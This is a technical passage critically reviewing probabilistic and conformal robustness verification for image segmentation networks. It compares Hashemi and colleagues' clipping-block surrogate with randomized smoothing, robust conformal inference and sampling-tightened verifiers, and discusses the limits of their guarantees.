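The robustness value is the measure with the most published data. In their main experiments, Hashemi and colleagues tested three networks: BiSeNet on CamVid street scenes, UNet1 on lung X-rays and UNet2 on OCTA-500 retinal scans. For each network they used 200 test images and two kinds of perturbation at three strengths each, for a total of 3,600 verifications. All had a coverage of 0.999 and a confidence of 0.997.

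One kind of perturbation changes the whole image. It has a limit on the total length of the change for CamVid and the lung X-rays, and on each pixel's change for the retinal scans. The other kind darkens randomly chosen bright pixels, which make up 1%, 3% or 6% of the image.

Hashemi and colleagues publish the average robustness values only as curves, so the ranges in this table come from the labelled axes of their plots and are approximate.

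| Network and images | Perturbation | Strengths | Average robustness value |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiSeNet, CamVid | Whole image, total length | 0.196, 0.392, 0.588 | 99.66% to 99.72% |
| UNet1, lung X-rays | Whole image, total length | 0.196, 0.392, 0.588 | 95.6% to 95.8% |
| UNet2, retinal scans | Whole image, per pixel | 5/255, 10/255, 15/255 | 95% to 98.5% |
| BiSeNet, CamVid | Darkening | 1%, 3%, 6% of pixels | 94% to 98% |
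| UNet1, lung X-rays | Darkening | 1%, 3%, 6% of pixels | 91% to 98% |
| UNet2, retinal scans | Darkening | 1%, 3%, 6% of pixels | 96.5% to 99% |

These robustness values are high for networks that exact verifiers could not analyse on the same machine, and they show that the intervals were narrow enough to certify most pixels. But robustness values depend on the network's stability, the strength of the perturbation and the fidelity of the surrogate, and the whole-image tests on CamVid tested all three only lightly. The largest perturbation, if spread evenly over the image's two million colour values, would change each one by about a tenth of a brightness step on the scale from 0 to 255.

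Two of the curves are oddly flat. As long as a network responds almost linearly, tripling the perturbation strength triples the width of the hull and of the error box. The share of uncertified pixels should then roughly triple too, unless the gaps between classes have an unusual distribution. It did on the retinal scans, rising from about 1.5% to about 5%. On CamVid it rose only from about 0.28% to 0.34%, and on the lung X-rays it stayed at around 4.3%. The surrogate's error scales with the perturbation in this regime, so it cannot easily explain a constant share. A group of pixels with almost tied scores could, but Hashemi and colleagues do not discuss it.

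The darkening tests are harder to interpret as evidence of fidelity, because the altered pixels end up far from their original values. Hashemi and colleagues say the strongest darkening sets a pixel's intensity to zero and the weakest darkens it only partly, with a perturbation level of 5/255 in every test. Their description suggests, but does not state, that this level is the width of the permitted range. If it is, a pixel that started above 150 out of 255 is almost black in every altered image. Its label may then change in all of them, in which case even a perfect surrogate would certify the pixel as non-robust. At the bottom of its range, the CamVid curve has about one uncertified pixel for each darkened one, and the lung X-ray curve has about one and a half.

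Separating these causes requires the shares of non-robust and unknown pixels, which the curves combine into a single figure. Hashemi and colleagues show coloured maps of the three statuses for one image per network, but give no counts. The unknown pixels could be divided further with almost no extra computation, because the calibration already requires 8,000 outputs and the program can record whether each pixel's label ever changes among them. A better surrogate or a better rule could help only with the unknown pixels whose label stayed the same in all 8,000 outputs.

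Verification took an average of 5.6 minutes per image for the lung X-rays, 9.8 minutes for the retinal scans and 18.3 minutes for CamVid. Run one at a time, the 3,600 verifications would take about 28 days. Running time depends mainly on the network's speed and the size of the calibration set, but these do not explain why the retinal scans took longer than the X-rays. The retinal network has 5.5 million parameters against 14.8 million for the X-ray network, its images have about a third as many pixels, and the calibration sets were the same size. The retinal scans may have taken longer because they used more principal components, which would lengthen every linear program, but the number used for each network is unpublished.

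### Whether the clipping block solves the problem

Hashemi and colleagues present the clipping block as the remedy for the trained surrogate's low fidelity, and say it provides "an accurate approximation of the original system". In the same paper, they write that the error comes mainly from the principal components and the clipping block.

Both statements can be true, because the new surrogate removes one source of error and adds another. The clipping block does not have to predict the output from 124,416 coefficients, but its residual and clipping error both grow when the outputs vary in many directions, which many independent coefficients can cause. The difficulty is now covering the network's outputs with 4,000 samples rather than learning its response.

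The strongest evidence for the clipping block would come from comparing it with the plain box on the same images. The only such comparison reported for a segmentation network is on Cityscapes, where the plain box did about as well. Fewer than one pixel in a thousand was uncertified there, so a surrogate could improve the result very little. The published comparison with other probabilistic methods uses those plain-box results, so it is not evidence for the surrogate.

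The darkening tests, which left several per cent of pixels uncertified, would be a much better place to compare the surrogate with the plain box. The comparison needs no further runs of the network, because the training outputs supply the plain box's centres and scales, and the program can compute each calibration output's plain-box score alongside its surrogate score. If the two sets of intervals were about equally wide, the linear programs would be unnecessary under the interval rule.

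The clipping-block paper also has no ablations, meaning tests that change one component at a time. Three would show where the error comes from:

- Varying the number of directions, N, would show how quickly the residual shrinks and how much the distance to the hull grows in exchange.
- Varying the number of training outputs, t, would show whether 4,000 is enough. Hashemi and colleagues consider it sufficient, but report no other value for the segmentation networks.
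- Reporting the residual and the clipping error separately would show which of the two determines the half-widths.

In an idealised case with 100 equal and independent directions, keeping all 100 leaves no residual, but clipping still leaves at least 41% of the squared movement unaccounted for. Keeping only 50 directions puts 50% of it in the residual, and clipping adds at least another 12%. Ten times as many training outputs would lower the 41% only to about 34%.

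In a network whose outputs vary mostly in five or ten directions, by contrast, a few more directions could remove almost all of the residual, and 4,000 samples would cover the remaining space well. The bound ratio of 0.5328 is consistent with either situation, since a large error box could come from too few directions or too few samples. The difference matters to an analyst with a fixed computing budget, because extra directions lengthen the linear programs but require no more runs of the network, while every extra training output requires another run for every image.

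## What the probability guarantee covers

For one CamVid image, Hashemi and colleagues report a coverage of 0.999 at a confidence of 0.997. If an altered image is drawn at random from the calibration distribution, there is at least a 0.999 probability that every pixel certified as robust keeps its label. The confidence means that there is at most a 0.3% chance of drawing a calibration set for which this guarantee fails.

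The guarantee does not limit what happens in the remaining one draw in a thousand. In such a draw, the network may change the label of a single certified pixel or label an entire pedestrian as road.

### What the guarantee depends on

The guarantee applies to the distribution from which the analyst drew the calibration samples. For the whole-image attacks on Cityscapes, Hashemi and colleagues assume that this distribution is uniform. If the altered images in practice follow another distribution, the coverage is unknown. The calibration samples must also be independent of one another and of everything used to build the surrogate and the scales.

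The guarantee also depends on the perturbation set. In the strongest darkening test on CamVid, the program first picked 41,472 bright pixels at random, and the analysis covered changes to only those pixels, so the guarantee does not apply if an attacker darkens others.

Every image needs its own calibration set. At 18.3 minutes per CamVid image, verifying one second of video at 30 frames per second would take over nine hours. The method can therefore test a network on a sample of images before anyone uses it, but it cannot certify the network's output on the images a car's camera records on the road.

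Each calibration set has a 0.003 probability of giving a coverage below 0.999, so this probably happened in about 11 of the 3,600 verifications in the main experiments. Each average robustness value depends on 200 guarantees, and the probability that all of them hold is only about 55%. The shortfalls are likely to be small, though, because the probability that a given calibration set leaves the coverage below 0.998 is about two in a million.

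### Random draws and the worst case

An attacker chooses coefficients rather than drawing them at random. For example, suppose a pixel's label depends on the sum of the 124,416 coefficients of the CamVid darkening attack, each rescaled to be uniform between −1 and 1. The sum reaches its worst value, 124,416, when every coefficient is 1. In a random draw, positive and negative coefficients nearly cancel. Each coefficient has a variance of 1/3, so the sum has a standard deviation of √(124,416/3), or about 204. The largest sum in 8,000 draws is typically 3.8 standard deviations above zero, at about 770, which is 0.6% of the worst value.

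| Coefficients | Worst value of the sum | Standard deviation | Typical largest of 8,000 draws | Share of worst value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.9998 | almost 100% |
| 100 | 100 | 5.8 | 22 | 22% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 58 | 220 | 2.2% |
| 124,416 | 124,416 | 204 | 770 | 0.6% |

More samples hardly help. A million draws would reach about 990, and the probability that a single draw gets even halfway to the worst value is below 10⁻⁶⁷⁰⁰.

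Now suppose that the pixel changes from road to sky when the sum exceeds 2,000. A random draw does this with probability about 5 × 10⁻²³, so a verifier that certifies the pixel as robust is correct under the probabilistic guarantee. But an attacker can cause the change by setting every coefficient to 0.017, less than 2% of its permitted maximum. Anyone with the network's weights can easily find the harmful direction, because one backward pass shows how the score responds to each coefficient.

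Real networks do not weight all coefficients equally. If a few coefficients dominate, random draws come much closer to the worst case, as the first rows of the table suggest. It is an open question how many coefficients matter for a typical CamVid pixel, and the calibration scores do not measure this.

A trained surrogate does not close the gap either, because an attacker can look for an image whose error falls outside the error box.

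### Certifying a noise-averaged network

Randomised smoothing is a sampling method whose guarantee does cover every input in a ball. The guarantee applies to a function that adds random noise to the image many times and takes a vote over the network's outputs, not to the network itself. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) extends the method from classifiers to segmentation with an algorithm called SegCertify.

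The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ in every colour value. For each pixel, the smoothed model returns the class that the network outputs most often on the noisy copies. Let p be the probability of that class. Moving the image by a vector δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ, and most of the new cloud overlaps the old one if δ is short compared with σ. The class's probability therefore cannot fall below

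$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\lVert\delta\rVert/\sigma\big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p), so no other class can win the vote. The bound holds for any function and any direction of δ, which is why it also covers an attacker's choice.

SegCertify fixes a threshold τ and certifies a pixel only if it can show that p exceeds τ. Otherwise it abstains. The certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(τ), or 0.82 for σ = 0.5 and τ = 0.95.

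The theorem of Fischer and colleagues states that the model with the threshold gives the same answer everywhere in the ball. The proof establishes the slightly weaker result that the model never returns a different class, which is what matters for safety. At the edge of the ball, the probability of the winning class may have dropped from 0.95 to just above 0.5, and there the model would abstain. Hashemi and colleagues repeat the error by describing the guarantee as requiring a probability of at least τ throughout the ball.

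SegCertify also needs stronger evidence for each pixel because it tests so many. A full Cityscapes image has 2,097,152 pixels, and Fischer and colleagues allow a probability of 0.001 that any certified pixel is wrong. Dividing this equally leaves 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per pixel. With 100 noisy copies and τ = 0.75, a pixel then passes only if at least 98 copies agree. With 500 copies and τ = 0.95, at least 499 must agree. Fischer and colleagues use the Holm correction, which relaxes the requirement slightly once the clearest pixels have passed. SegCertify still abstains on some pixels because it uses too few copies, not because of the network.

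*Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2024) presents AdaptiveCertify, an algorithm that reduces the abstentions. If a pixel's predicted label varies between car and truck, the algorithm certifies the pixel as a vehicle. It picks the level of detail from a separate set of noisy copies, so the choice does not invalidate the test.

### The Cityscapes comparison

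Hashemi and colleagues compare the plain box with both smoothing algorithms on 200 Cityscapes images. Their table lists the percentage of pixels that each method left uncertified.

| σ | τ | Radius | SegCertify | AdaptiveCertify | Plain box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 7 | 5 | 0.064 |
| 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 14 | 10 | 0.068 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 26 | 15 | 0.071 |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 12 | 9 | 0.073 |
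| 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 22 | 18 | 0.073 |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 39 | 28 | 0.076 |

The published table wrongly credits the SegCertify column to Fiacchini and Alamo, whose paper is about linear systems with correlated disturbances. The column contains SegCertify results measured by Anani and colleagues. The smoothing columns come from their paper, and only the plain-box column is a new measurement.

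The plain box leaves between 100 and 500 times fewer pixels uncertified than SegCertify, but its requirement is much easier to meet. A Cityscapes image has 6,291,456 colour values, so Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 1,250, while the ball in that row of the table has a radius of 0.82. Across the table, the noise that SegCertify adds is between 1,500 and 3,700 times as long as the perturbation it certifies against. Its abstentions therefore reflect how often the network's labels change under heavy noise. The plain box only requires the labels to stay the same under random changes about as long as the radius, which are too small to see.

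The samples used to build the plain box also cover the ball too thinly to find an attack. In a space with six million dimensions, a random point of the ball has almost no component along any particular direction. Among 921 calibration samples, the largest movement in the direction an attacker would choose is typically about 0.13% of the radius. This fits the last column, where the uncertified share rises by less than a fifth from the first row to the last while the radius grows almost fivefold.

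Several smaller differences also affect the numbers. The plain box has a coverage of 0.99, whereas SegCertify allows no misses inside its ball. AdaptiveCertify counts a pixel as certified even if its label is only "vehicle". Anani and colleagues found that the two smoothing algorithms certified similar numbers of pixels at the finest level of detail, so AdaptiveCertify's gain comes from the coarser labels. The resolutions may also differ. Fischer and colleagues certify 1,024 × 2,048 pixels, while the plain box covers an output of 256 × 512.

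Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that the two formulations differ. Their paper and VeriVITAL both present it as an advantage that the conformal guarantee applies to the original network. Smoothing cannot offer this guarantee, because removing the noise shrinks the certified ball to a single point. This helps someone who will deploy the original network, but the conformal guarantee does not cover an attacker.

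A user who needs protection from attackers has to deploy the smoothed model and accept lower accuracy and longer running times. On full-size Cityscapes images, Fischer and colleagues report a pixel accuracy of 0.97 for an ordinary network, 0.91 for one trained on noisy images, and 0.88 for SegCertify with σ = 0.25. With σ = 0.5, SegCertify's accuracy fell to 0.34. SegCertify took about 93 seconds per image, compared with half a second for a single run of the network.

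A fairer test would attack the original network inside each ball and count how many pixels that the plain box certifies change their label. Fischer and colleagues show one street scene in which such an attack ruins the segmentation of an unprotected model, so there is no reason to expect the count to be zero.

### Allowing for a shifted distribution

Hashemi and colleagues suggest that robust conformal inference could extend their method to the worst-case distribution "at a modest cost", but they leave this to future work. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues developed the technique in *Robust Validation* (2020) to produce prediction sets that stay valid when new data differ somewhat from the calibration data.

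The analyst first chooses a measure of distance between distributions and a limit ρ on how far the new distribution may be from the calibration distribution. Cauchois and colleagues prove that the threshold needed for the worst distribution within this limit is the ordinary threshold at a higher coverage level, which depends only on ρ, the distance measure and the target coverage. The analyst can therefore keep the same sorted scores and pick a higher rank, as in the powertrain experiment.

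For the χ² divergence, which is half the average squared deviation of the probability ratio from 1, there is a simple formula. If a threshold has coverage β on the calibration distribution, its coverage on any distribution within the limit is at least

$$\beta-\sqrt{2\rho\,\beta(1-\beta)}$$

With β = 0.999 and ρ = 0.01, which allows the probabilities of images to change by about 14% on average, the guaranteed coverage from the original 8,000 runs of the network falls to 0.9945. Restoring it to 0.999 requires calibrating to a miss probability of about 0.000045, which takes about 176,000 runs. For CamVid, this takes about 4.5 hours per image, or about 41 hours if ρ = 0.1.

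When the shift is measured by total variation, the largest change in the probability of any event, the guaranteed coverage falls by exactly the permitted shift, but never below zero. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) gives this closed form. Suppose that an attacker supplies one image in 500 and the rest follow the calibration distribution. The shift may then be as large as 0.002, and because the formula counts all the attacker's images as misses, no number of samples can guarantee coverage above 0.998.

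The calibration distribution is uniform, so it gives any single image a probability of zero. An attacker who always uses one image therefore produces a distribution at a total variation distance of 1 from it, and the guaranteed coverage is zero. The χ² divergence is infinite in this case, while the coverage theorem of Cauchois and colleagues requires a finite one. Allowing for a shifted distribution therefore doesn't extend the guarantee to a single worst input, however large the allowance.

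The guarantee doesn't cover much weaker attackers either. In the sum example, an attacker could draw random coefficients that average 0.017 instead of 0. The sum would then lie about ten standard deviations from its usual value, and the total variation distance would exceed 0.999999.

A harmless change to the distribution of images can also produce a total variation near 1. If each of the 124,416 coefficients ranged over an interval 1% narrower, almost no draw from the original distribution would fall inside the new box, so the total variation between the two distributions would be nearly 1, but the scores would hardly change. Cauchois and colleagues therefore require a limit only on the shift in the scores, which can be much smaller than the shift in the images. But to set this limit for an attacker, the analyst has to know how far an attacker can move the network's outputs, which is what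 verification was meant to determine.

Robust conformal inference is better suited to ordinary drift, such as real camera noise that differs slightly from the simulated noise. Cauchois and colleagues motivate it with newly collected test images for two standard benchmarks, on which classifiers lost 3% to 15% of their accuracy. They estimate a plausible ρ from data with a method they call heuristic. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) refines the approach by separating changes in the inputs from changes in how outputs depend on them. Only the inputs can change when the network is fixed, so the refinement might give smaller reachable sets here.

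### Bounding the probability by proof

A verifier can also bound the probability of safety without the uncertainty that comes from sampling. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assumes Gaussian inputs and cuts the input space into boxes. CROWN then tries to prove that all inputs in a box are safe or that all are unsafe. The probability of each box follows from the normal distribution. The total probability of the boxes proved safe is a lower bound on the probability of safety, and one minus the total for the boxes proved unsafe is an upper bound.

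The algorithm repeatedly takes the undecided box with the highest probability and cuts it into smaller boxes, until the total probability of the undecided boxes falls below a chosen tolerance. To decide where to cut, it draws random samples, keeps mainly those whose outputs lie near the border between safe and unsafe, and fits a regression tree to them so that the cuts follow that border. A badly placed cut wastes time but cannot make the bounds wrong, because CROWN checks every box. The bounds hold with certainty for the stated distribution, so they have no confidence level. If CROWN proves every box safe, the result is also a worst-case proof for the whole region the boxes cover.

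Splitting the inputs into boxes is difficult here because there are so many of them. Li and colleagues report better accuracy than earlier methods and up to ten times the speed of basic branch and bound, on tests that include a rocket-landing controller and the ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance networks. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, so halving each one gives 32 boxes. Halving each of 124,416 coefficients would give a number of boxes more than 37,000 digits long. Choosing the cuts well helps only if a few coefficients decide the outcome. CROWN would also need to bound millions of label comparisons in every box.

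### Sampling inside a verifier

The ranges that CROWN proves for the inputs to hidden neurons are often too wide, which loosens the bounds on the output. PT-LiRPA (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025, *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*) replaces these ranges with the smallest and largest values observed at each neuron when the network runs on random inputs from the perturbation set.

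In a small network with two inputs, the true output range is −33 to 18.9. CROWN alone gives −42 to 24.3, and with ranges from 10,000 samples it gives −34.4 to 24.2. On image classifiers, Marzari and colleagues certified perturbations up to 3.62 times as large as worst-case verifiers did. Part of that gain comes from the weaker guarantee, because a range taken from samples can miss inputs that a proven range must include.

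Their basic theorem covers only a chosen fraction of the perturbation set, with a chosen confidence, so it resembles the conformal guarantee. Its sample-size formula counts the risk at only one end of each neuron's range. For a single neuron, with a fraction of 0.999 and a confidence of 0.99, the formula gives 4,603 samples, while covering both ends takes about 6,600. This is easy to correct. The theorem also divides the permitted failures among all the neurons, as the union bound does for logits, and this is a bigger obstacle for segmentation. With a million hidden neurons, the same fraction and confidence would take about 18 billion samples per neuron.

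Marzari and colleagues extend the guarantee to every input in the perturbation set in two ways. The first bounds the error using how fast a neuron's value can change with the input, but they concede that this bound becomes too loose when the input has many dimensions. The second extrapolates from the most extreme sampled values using extreme-value theory, which describes the distribution of the largest of many random numbers. This requires the tail of the sampled values to have a particular shape all the way to the true extreme. In the example with 124,416 coefficients, the worst value is about 160 times as far out as the largest of 8,000 draws, and the samples contain no information about the tail's shape between those two points.
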